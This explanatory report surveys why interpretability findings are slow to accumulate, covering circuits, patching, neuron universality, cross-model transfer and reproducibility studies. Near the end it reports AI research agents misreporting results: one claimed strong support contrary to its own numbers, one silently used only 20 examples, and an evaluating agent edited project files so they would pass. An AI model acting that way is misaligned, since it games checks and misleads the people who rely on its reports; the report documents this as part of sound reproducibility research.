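# Why interpretability findings are slow to accumulate: incentives, model access and shared models

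## What is cumulative interpretability research, and what is said to prevent it?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs, mostly by examining the network's internal workings. Developers design the training process, but nobody chooses what each of the network's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that many researchers still call the field "pre-paradigmatic" and that several of its foundational problems remain unsolved. A common complaint is that its findings do not accumulate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls for standard ways of evaluating results so that interpretability can grow from "a collection of promising techniques into a cumulative scientific discipline".

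*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known result that illustrates the complaint. It set out to explain how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Some of the 26 detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to steer a third group away from "John", and the third group copies "Mary" to the output.

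Wang and colleagues offered their work as evidence that researchers can use this method to understand large models. Their experiments on one network cannot show whether a model released in 2026 contains the same arrangement of attention heads, a similar one, or something else.

### What researchers report

When a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Most interpretability findings are about these activations or the components that compute them.

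The simplest kind of finding comes from a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a concept from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about sentiment, but the network may not use it. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so its success is best treated as a hypothesis about what the network uses.

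A circuit is a more ambitious object. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with components such as attention heads as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and define a circuit as a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour. To test their circuit, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, then measured how well the remainder did the task. They asked whether the circuit performs as well as the full model (faithfulness), includes every component the model uses for the task (completeness), and contains no irrelevant ones (minimality). Their circuit did much better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest tests. They left the model's other main components, the layers between the attention layers, for later work.

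Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address another problem, which is that a single neuron often reacts to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, and can do so because only a few concepts are active at a time. An SAE is a second, small network trained to convert an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and to rebuild the original activation from that list. Each entry in the list is a candidate "feature", which a researcher names after looking at the texts that activate it.

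The word "feature" also causes confusion. Williams and colleagues point out that it sometimes refers to something inside the model, such as a direction in the space of activations, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. If two teams report a sentiment feature in two different models, they may agree only that both models respond to sentiment, and the models could still encode it differently.

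### How an intervention tests a causal claim

A mechanistic claim says that particular parts of a model cause a particular behaviour, and to test it researchers have to change those parts. The usual tool is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out which components handle the landmark, a researcher can proceed as follows:

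1. Choose a second prompt that differs only in the point of interest, here "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt (the clean run) and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Louvre prompt (the corrupted run), but overwrite one component's activations with those saved from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", and repeat for every component of interest.

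*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, recommends dividing the effect by the gap between the two unpatched runs. If $m$ is the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris", one way to write the score is

$$s = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the preference for "Rome", and a score of 0 means that it changed nothing.

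A researcher can also patch the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this is a different test. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows whether it is necessary to maintain it. If either of two heads can do the job alone, corrupting one has no effect, and a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly dismiss both. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, where "backup" heads copy the right name only when the usual heads are disabled.

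Patching also detects only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts, so the Colosseum and Louvre pair would not reveal what makes the model answer with a city at all. The result may not hold for kinds of prompt that were not tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore asks researchers to show that patching restores the behaviour, removing the components destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples they had set aside. Even a finding that meets this demanding standard may have been tested in only one network.

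### Three conditions for accumulation

Research is cumulative when other people can repeat its results, researchers know the scope of those results, and later work builds on them.

Reproduction means running the analysis again on the same model to see whether the finding returns. A finding generalises if it also holds in other models, which is what the reader with the 2026 model cares about. A circuit might reappear every time anyone looks for it in GPT-2 small and exist in no other model. That finding would still be usable, provided somebody had checked that it holds only in GPT-2 small.

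Later work can build on a result in a modest way by studying the same model further. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task to study the prompts that the model gets wrong, partly because earlier work on the circuit provides a comparison. Using the circuit to predict how a different model behaves would require knowing how far the circuit generalises.

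How much it matters that a finding's scope is unknown depends on what interpretability is for. Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) borrows two terms long used in psychology. Idiographic research describes an individual case, while nomothetic research seeks general laws and studies individual cases as a sample from a larger population. The paper defines a single case, or model instance, by its architecture $A$, initial parameters $\theta$ and training data $D$. Changing any of these produces a different instance, which may not contain the same circuit.

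On this view, GPT-2 small is a sample of one, and it is unclear what population it represents. Trott sees no clear principle for deciding what would make a sample of language models representative. He adds that existing models are not a fair sample of possible ones, since companies and research groups built most of them for their own purposes. "The same circuit" also needs a definition. A head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so it would mean little whether or not two models had a name-copying head in the same position. Trott's minimum requirement is that components in both models perform the same function, wherever they are.

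Trott accepts that generalisation would be no concern if interpretability were idiographic, seeking only to explain individual models. But he doubts that this describes the field, whose early programme hoped for "universal" circuits. He quotes Olah and colleagues, who helped to found that programme in 2020, on what is at stake. If different networks learn the same features and circuits, researchers could compile something like a periodic table and look up its entries in each new model. If they mostly do not, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

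The idiographic position is stronger than this exchange suggests. Someone auditing a particular model before its release needs facts about that model, and a general law is useful only to the extent that it supplies them. Automated tools strengthen the point, because if software could easily map the circuits of each new model, nobody would need to infer them from GPT-2. Trott answers that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the mapped models resemble one another and differ. That seems right, though scientists need that vocabulary more than auditors do. Auditors do depend on another kind of generalisation, since a method that researchers validated on older models has to work on the new one. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the question of whether methods transfer between models from the question of whether conclusions do, and treat both as open.

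### The suspected obstacles

Three features of the research community might keep findings from accumulating.

- **Incentives:** publishers, employers and funders may reward a new finding more than a check of an old one, a pattern that *From Papers to Progress* (2026) describes in software engineering.
- **Access:** researchers outside the AI companies generally cannot examine the internals of the most capable models, and for most models, as Trott notes, nobody has released the alternative training runs or intermediate copies that a test of generalisation may need.
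- **Choice of standard models:** researchers have concentrated on a few convenient model families, and Sharkey and colleagues find no consensus on which networks the field should study in common.

All three explanations are social, and in principle a research community could fix the causes they describe by behaving differently. The rival explanation is that the problem lies in the methods or in the networks themselves.

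In the milder version of the rival explanation, researchers claim more than their methods can establish. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting claims into three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence at one level does not support claims at the next. For example, a probe may show that researchers can predict a model's refusal of harmful requests from a layer's activations. An intervention at that layer may change how often the model refuses on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention would work against a new way of tricking the model. If a paper makes either claim and it later fails elsewhere, the failure was predictable from the evidence.

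*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found apparent brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Their error was statistical and easy to correct. Méloux and colleagues ran a similar exercise on a language model with random parameters, which had learned nothing, and a probe still predicted the sentiment of film reviews from its activations with some success. They suggest comparing every finding with the result of the same method on a randomised network, but call this "a very low bar" because they think the deeper problem is identifiability.

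In statistics, a model is identifiable if different values of its unknown parameters always imply different observations:

$$\theta \neq \theta' \implies P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}.$$

In this analogy, $\theta$ stands for a proposed explanation of a network, no longer for the network's initial parameters, and $P_\theta$ stands for the measurements a researcher can take. If two different circuits imply the same measurements, the data cannot distinguish them, and which one a researcher reports will depend on incidental decisions about datasets and settings. Another team with other settings may then report a different circuit, and the two circuits may imply different behaviour on prompts that neither team tried. Findings would therefore be harder to reproduce and generalise, even with ideal incentives and open access to every model. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that identifiability is only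 an analogy for now, since nobody has yet cast interpretability as a formal problem of statistical inference.

Some difficulties may come from the networks themselves, and better statistics would not remove them. When several pathways can each produce a behaviour, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, there may be no single mechanism to find. And if networks that differ in size, data or starting parameters solve the same task in different ways, even a careful finding about one will not carry over to the others.

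The two accounts imply different remedies. If the obstacles are social, more shared models and more credit for checking should let findings accumulate with roughly the existing methods. If the methods cannot single out one explanation, the same reforms would mainly produce more incompatible circuits. But the accounts overlap, because weak methods survive longer where nobody has to test them, so a failure to generalise could have a technical cause that went unnoticed for social reasons. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) says that the field has grown without widely enforced standards for auditing experiments, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that it lacks the clear signals of success that benchmarks give the rest of machine learning.

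## How far does a finding in one model hold in another?

Researchers must decide what counts as finding the same mechanism in a second model before they can say whether it carries over. Suppose a researcher knows of a name-copying head in GPT-2 small and finds another in a newer model, but in a different layer, formed at a different stage of training and receiving its input from different heads. The two heads match under Trott's minimum requirement, which is that both components perform the same function. Because the researcher might also want to know how else they compare, Trott sets out five "axes of correspondence" along which mechanisms can agree or differ. He takes the idea from neuroscientists, who compare cells in different brains by function, gene expression, timing and connections, even though every brain is different.

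### What could "the same mechanism" mean?

Trott's main example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in a text. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones, and the weights determine how much information the head takes from each. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared and "Ada" appears again, an induction head puts most of its weight on "Lovelace" and makes the model more likely to produce it next. The induction head can find "Lovelace" because a head in an earlier layer has already moved information from each token to the next, so the activations at "Lovelace" contain information about "Ada". Researchers call the earlier head a previous-token head, and the pair an induction circuit.

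Induction heads do well on four of the five axes:

- Functional: the components do the same job. Researchers have found heads that meet the definition of an induction head in models of many sizes.
- Developmental: the components form at similar points in training. Induction heads emerge after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of very different sizes.
- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth. Induction heads tend to form at similar relative depths.
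- Relational: they interact with other components in similar ways. Induction heads do so by definition, since an induction circuit includes a previous-token head.
- Configurational: they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights, or produce a similar geometric shape. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a plain-language account of his paper, knows of no study that has checked this for induction heads.

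The relational result is not really evidence, because a head without the right partner would not have qualified. Trott also suggests that induction heads recur so widely because they work on sequences of tokens, which are what a language model processes, and help predict the next token, which is what training rewards. Induction heads are therefore close to a best case for findings that hold across models, since researchers defined many other proposed mechanisms in terms of human concepts, such as honesty or refusal, and networks do not necessarily all divide up their work along those lines.

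### An experiment on timing and position

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads. He used 36 models from Pythia, a suite of openly available language models trained on the same data. They came in four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with nine versions of each. The nine versions of each size differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. He ran each model at 16 checkpoints, or copies saved during training, on the Natural Stories Corpus, ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

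He scored every head $h$ by the average weight it puts on the immediately preceding token. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,i-1).$$

The sum starts at 2 because the first token has no predecessor. Take the sentence "Dogs chase red balls", counting each word as one token. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 from "chase" to "Dogs", 0.8 from "red" to "chase" and 0.7 from "balls" to "red". Then

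$$R_h = \frac{0.9+0.8+0.7}{3} = 0.8.$$

A head that spread its weight evenly would score $(1/2+1/3+1/4)/3$, or about 0.36, on the same sentence. On a 20-token sentence it would score only about 0.14, so a high score on ordinary prose is unlikely to come from such a head.

Strong previous-token attention appeared at around 1,000 training steps in all four model sizes, after about 2 billion tokens. Trott took the highest-scoring head in each model at each checkpoint and fitted one smooth curve to all the models together, with the training step as the only predictor. The curve accounted for 95% of the variation. The remaining differences were related to model size, as larger models tended to start slightly earlier, rise more steeply and reach a higher peak. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

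Those correlations make the result look somewhat stronger than it is. Every trajectory starts low, rises and ends higher, so any two that rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints also come from the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, which helps date the onset but leaves only four checkpoints for the rest of training. Because Trott tracked only the highest score in each model, his curve would look much the same if one head lost its previous-token behaviour and another acquired it.

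The position of the heads was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, which have six layers, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers but little other agreement. When Trott instead scored heads by comparing attention to the previous token with attention to the current one, the results on position changed but the results on timing did not.

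*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same split in a more demanding ability, distinguishing the senses of an ambiguous word. The Pythia-14M seeds improved along very similar trajectories, but the layer containing the key attention heads varied from seed to seed. Models with the same architecture, training data and similar learning curves can therefore perform the same task in different layers.

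Trott concedes two limits. First, an attention pattern does not prove what a head does. A head may attend mostly to the previous token without the model using what it copies, and Trott did not intervene on any head to check. Second, his models are closely related and share one training recipe. He presents this as a deliberately easy test, because if mechanisms did not correspond across these models, there would be little hope that they correspond anywhere.

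### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues' hope for a periodic table of circuits depends on the universality hypothesis, one of three speculative claims they made about neural networks. Later researchers had to specify the level at which networks were supposed to agree. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels, and agreement at one does not imply agreement at the next. Two networks may give the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, hold the same information in their activations, or contain individual components that do the same specialised job.

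They tested the last and strictest of these on individual neurons, using five versions each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium that differed in their seeds. This is about the smallest change one can make to a model, so they expected the result to give a rough bound on the similarity between less closely related networks. For each neuron $i$ in the first model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. Some good matches will turn up by chance among so many neurons, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and subtracted the second result from the first:

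$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right).$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is a correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ is a correlation with a random mixture of neurons. If a neuron's best correlations averaged 0.75 with real neurons and 0.2 with mixtures, its excess correlation would be 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5 universal, while admitting that there is no principled threshold.

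Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The neurons that passed were unusually easy to interpret. Some activate on words beginning with a particular letter, when the previous token contains a comma, or in medical text. One lowers the probability that the model will write a number between 1700 and 2050.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five seeds of GPT-2 small through training. With a similar criterion, the universal share rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000. The choice of cut-off affected the share more than the additional training did. At the last checkpoint, the share was 11.3% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cut-off of 0.6. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next. Nandan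 and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, whereas switching off all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, the second result would mean that GPT-2 small hardly needs about 95% of these neurons, so it would be sensible to repeat the measurement before relying on it.

Only a few per cent of neurons are universal, so no single catalogue of neurons can cover every model. But this is weaker evidence against shared features, since two networks could represent the same concepts with different mixtures of neurons. SAEs are supposed to undo the mixing, and Nandan and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues that found significant alignment between SAE features in different models. The comparison is difficult because, as *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out, each SAE has its own list of features, and nothing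 indicates which features in one list correspond to those in another. Researchers have to match the features themselves, and even SAEs trained on the same model can learn different ones.

### Circuits that keep their outline and change their parts

The most detailed evidence that circuits transfer within a model family comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied four simple tasks in Pythia models: the Mary-and-John task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They extracted circuits from models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points in training. Each circuit was the smallest set of connections they could find that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

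Individual heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another, which promoted the next item in a sequence, stopped doing so late in training, just as a head six layers further on started. The model's performance remained stable throughout. Trott's measure follows only the strongest head at each moment, so it could not have detected one head taking over from another.

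Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They worked out the Mary-and-John circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M and found three steps similar to those in GPT-2 small. They then measured how much of the relevant effect each step accounted for at other checkpoints and in larger models. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads at the final step. They did not change suddenly when individual heads swapped roles.

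The details differed. Pythia-160M did not use duplicate-token heads, one of the types that detect the repeated name, but the larger models did. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of words already in the text, worked against the correct answer in GPT-2 small but supported it in Pythia. Circuit size also tended to increase with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. Someone who learned the circuit from GPT-2 small would know what kinds of head to look for in Pythia, but would be wrong about the effect of copy-suppression heads.

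The measurements show that a known algorithm is present and important in the larger models, but with a score of 50% or 70%, other algorithms may also contribute to the answer. Tigges and colleagues warn that they studied only one model family and only tasks that small models can do. More complex tasks may permit a wider range of algorithms, and models may differ more in which ones they use.

### One sum, and a dispute about how many algorithms

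The most detailed debate over whether two networks use the same algorithm concerns modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 plus 3 is 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier work had found that such a network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this "Clock" algorithm in a standard one-layer transformer. When they fixed the attention weights so that the network could not adjust them to the input, they found a different procedure, which they named "Pizza".

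Both procedures start by turning each number $t$ into a point on a circle, $(\cos wt, \sin wt)$, where $w$ sets the spacing between consecutive numbers. To compute $a+b$, the network gives each candidate answer $c$ a score and picks the highest. The scores are

$$Q^{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

$$Q^{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The Clock algorithm requires the network to multiply its two inputs, which adjustable attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and determines which slice of the disc the average falls in. Its score is also multiplied by the average's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, as do 2 and 8, so both pairs average to the centre. The algorithm can't identify a slice there, so it can't tell that the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10. A network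 can compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

The outputs fitted this account. For the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores on each of three circles, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. This network's confidence in the correct answer also depended on the difference between $a$ and $b$, as expected from the extra factor, while the standard network's did not. Some networks ran several algorithms in parallel. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes to a model's design or starting weights can produce a qualitatively different solution, even when the dataset stays the same.

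McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm, and compare them to a search procedure that one programmer implements with a list and another with a queue. In their view, the shared algorithm is an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, they say, each neuron activates only when the answer belongs to a certain group of numbers, and enough overlapping groups give one number more support than the others.

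If the proposal is right, the number of distinct frequencies a network needs (the spacings of its circles) should grow only with the logarithm of the size of the clock. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention, over a wide range of clock sizes. A follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes a stronger claim. It compares hundreds of circuits, treating all the neurons that contribute to one representation as a single object, and concludes that fixed and adjustable attention lead to representations with equivalent geometry.

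Much of the dispute depends on the level of description. A sufficiently abstract description will make almost any two solutions to a problem look alike, so agreement at that level is useful only if the description also makes predictions, as the logarithmic rule does. The Clock and Pizza formulas also predict which sums a particular network will answer with the lowest confidence, which the logarithmic rule does not. The rule also doesn't determine which frequencies a network uses. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three transformers to add on a 53-hour clock, each with a different seed. All three learned to add by rotation but used different sets of frequencies. Anyone editing one of these networks would need to know its frequencies and could not learn them from the other two.

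### Tests across model families

Model families differ in architecture, training data and how they divide text into tokens, so agreement between them is better evidence of generality than agreement between seeds. Schiffman's main experiment used six models from four families, ranging from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, to a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. He looked for "cores", small sets of directions in a layer's activations that are active during a task and affect the output. A core passes his test if the model can still do the task when only those directions are kept at that layer, but can't when they are removed.

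For subject-verb agreement, the core in every model was a single direction in the late layers that separates singular from plural. Reversing it on the prompt "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Schiffman also compared where each prompt falls along this direction in different models. The positions had correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 between families.

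Some agreement between models was to be expected, because any model that gets verbs right must somehow distinguish singular from plural, and Schiffman's method is designed to find the directions that control this choice. But the method could have found more than one direction, and the correlations remained positive after he removed the effect of the grammatical number of the nouns in the prompt.

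The Mary-and-John task was a harder test because it takes several steps. Schiffman found one core at the repeated name, between a quarter and half of the way through each network, and another at the final word, roughly three-quarters of the way through or later. He fitted a linear map from the first core to the second and used it to predict how the second would respond when he swapped the repeated name. A model's own map predicted 77% of the response on average. A map from another model predicted 60% when he aligned the two models' activations, and none when he scrambled the alignment. This is unusually direct evidence that a finding in one model can predict what happens inside another. However, it concerns sets of directions and does not show whether the same kinds of attention head produce them.

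Other cross-family studies found less agreement between models, particularly about which layers are involved. *Test, then Route* (2026) studied how models follow if-then rules stated in a prompt. Qwen3-8B and two sizes of Gemma 3 tested the condition at a comparable relative depth in six languages (about 0.6 in the Gemma models). The later stage, at which the answer becomes readable, was less consistent. It began between layers 29 and 35 in the larger Gemma model, depending on the language, but at layer 30 in all six languages in Qwen3-8B. *What, Where, and How* found no common location for the structure of computer code, which appeared early in a DeepSeek model and late in a Qwen model.

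*Beyond Patching* (2026) grouped tasks by how similarly a model processes them and found nearly the same groups in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, although the similarities within groups were weaker in Pythia. But the components that many tasks share were in the early layers of GPT-2 small and in the middle and late layers of Pythia. The measurements on Pythia were noisier, which may account for part of the difference.

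*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports a larger contrast, in how many heads a task depends on. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80% of its performance. At about 1.5 billion parameters, the Mary-and-John task took two removals in Pythia and one in Qwen2.5. Continuing a repeated random sequence took 22 in Pythia and 6 in Qwen2.5, and recalling facts took 50 and 1. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia does not. In this design, several heads share the parts that determine what they match and copy. If he is right, circuits in many current models will be concentrated in fewer heads than work on older models suggests, because heads in most leading models share these parts in some way.

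There are several reasons to be careful with this result. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data and recipe, so only matched models trained with and without the shared design could isolate its effect. Disrupting a shared part affects six or seven heads at once in these Qwen models, so a single removal may do more damage than it does in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer for both names and facts. Damage there might prevent the model from processing the text at all, and his controls do not rule this out because they removed heads in other layers. It would also explain why Schiffman found the Mary-and-John computation in much later layers of a larger Qwen2.5 model.

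Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, but the circuit that Tigges and colleagues found in the same model includes induction heads. The two studies used different tests, and a head may help to trace a repeated name even if it can't continue a random sequence. Someone comparing model families could mistake the effect of different tests for a difference between the models.

### Which claims transfer best

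The claim most likely to hold from one model to another is that some component performs a simple operation useful for predicting text, such as copying from an earlier occurrence. Claims about when such components form during training have also held up well, though most of the evidence comes from Pythia, whose models were all trained on the same data. In a model family trained on a different mix of data, the components might form in the same order but at different points in training.

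The outline of an algorithm is the next most likely finding to hold in another model. Every model family examined so far seems to do the Mary-and-John task by detecting the repeated name and using that information to choose the other one, so this is a reasonable first hypothesis about a new model. It is less safe to assume that each type of head contributes in the same way, as the copy-suppression heads show. Relative depth helps in deciding where to look first, but the results on code are a reason not to rely on it.

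Claims about particular heads or neurons, or about the number of components in a circuit, transfer worst. Many don't hold when the same model is trained from a different random seed, and some don't hold at another checkpoint of the same training run. Yet these are the claims an engineer needs to monitor or edit a model. Knowing that a new model probably has name-copying heads somewhere in its later layers shortens the search, but the engineer still has to find them and repeat the causal tests.

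All of this evidence comes from tasks that researchers can score with a word or two of output, in models of at most 32 billion parameters. Venkatesh, discussing his own result, calls it an open question whether mechanisms behind deception or the pursuit of goals would transfer in the same way. There is some reason to expect them to transfer less well, since such behaviour allows more than one solution and may be less closely tied to predicting the next token.

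## Do results hold when the same model is studied again?

When researchers fail to find a GPT-2 small circuit in Pythia, the natural explanation is that the two models work differently. But the circuit might also fail to appear the next time someone looks for it in GPT-2 small. There are three ways to check a finding on the model it came from:

- Rerunning: run the original code again and compare the numbers.
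- Reanalysis: repeat the analysis with other choices that are equally reasonable, such as a new sample of texts or a new random seed.
- Null test: apply the method where there should be nothing to find, such as a network with random weights.

Code that does not run was usually written in haste, and the researchers who wrote it can fix it. If a result changes with an arbitrary setting, the sample may have been too small, or the method may be unable to answer the question, however carefully researchers use it. If a method produces equally good explanations for an untrained network, its success on a trained network is weak evidence about what that network learned.

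### Rerunning the code

Peer reviewers rarely have time to run a paper's code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents, to do it for them. The agents read a project's files, run the code, and try to reproduce the results from the plan and code without seeing the original report. Bai and colleagues tried the system on 30 interpretability projects. Ten were code repositories from human research, including the study of universal neurons by Gurnee and colleagues. AI agents had produced the other 20, of which ten tried to replicate known results, such as the Mary-and-John circuit, and ten investigated open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

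MechEvalAgent marked each project against a yes-or-no checklist, which included whether the code ran, whether the conclusions matched the recorded results, and whether a repeat gave figures within 5% of the original. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one item on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, which covers whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agree.

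The 90% figure makes the field look worse than it is. MechEvalAgent assessed every project three times and counted a failure in any one of the three. The reproducibility items also penalised redundant code, which doesn't affect whether a result is right. Human experts agreed with MechEvalAgent on the redundancy item only 30 to 40% of the time. Across individual checklist items, the human repositories passed 78.9% of the checks and the AI agents' projects passed about 75%.

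Some of the failures in the human repositories were clearly due to a lack of care. One project, on removing concepts from language models, lacked the code for two analyses reported in its paper. Another, on how models keep track of characters' beliefs, included a notebook that would not open because of a missing bracket. Neither problem suggests that the findings are wrong. More seriously, four of the ten human repositories and all 20 of the agents' projects failed the check on reporting error bars or statistical tests for their key results. Without these, nobody can say how different a repeated study's result has to be before it counts as a failure.

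In one replication, MechEvalAgent repeated another agent's study of how a model completes acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". The first agent had reported a logit correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. (Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens.) MechEvalAgent found an overlapping circuit but a correlation of 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three of its runs. It arose because one line of the first agent's code computed the correlation on only the first 20 examples, which that agent didn't mention, while MechEvalAgent used the whole dataset. The human expert who checked the project did not notice this.

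The repeat produced a higher correlation than the original, 0.72 compared with 0.66, but still failed because the gap exceeded 5%. If the agent computed the correlation across those 20 examples, a 95% confidence interval around 0.66 would run from about 0.31 to 0.85, so 0.72 would be unsurprising. The fault lay in the undisclosed shortcut, and the circuit itself may be fine. The failure also doesn't count against the human study that first described an acronym circuit, because MechEvalAgent was checking another agent's work.

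Other agents drew conclusions that contradicted their own numbers. One wrote that its results "strongly" supported the known account of the Mary-and-John task. But its circuit, running alone, retained −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, meaning that it slightly favoured the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published conclusion. In another project, on unanswerable questions, removing the supposed circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

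MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts identified, and 51 others that they had missed. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one expert reviewer, so their reviews are a limited standard for comparison. In early runs, the evaluating agent sometimes edited a project's files so that the project would pass.

### Testing a claim without the code

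Rerunning a paper's code repeats any mistakes in it, so Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *Mechanist*. Their system, also called Mechanist, is a group of AI agents that design and run interpretability experiments with a library of 32 methods. They gave the system only the claim from each of 16 recent papers, without the paper or its code. They gave the same task to two other systems, Claude Code (Anthropic's general coding agent) and AI Scientist.

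Three human experts and two language models scored every attempt on its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis. The human experts gave Mechanist 83% to 92% on these dimensions, about 9 to 13% more than Claude Code and 31 to 38% more than AI Scientist.

These scores measure how well each system conducted its experiments, not the share of claims that held up. The judges considered, for example, whether a system kept its training and test data apart, used suitable controls, and drew conclusions that matched its numbers. An attempt that contradicted the original paper could still score well if it gave a plausible reason for the difference, so a score of 87% doesn't show how many of the 16 claims are true.

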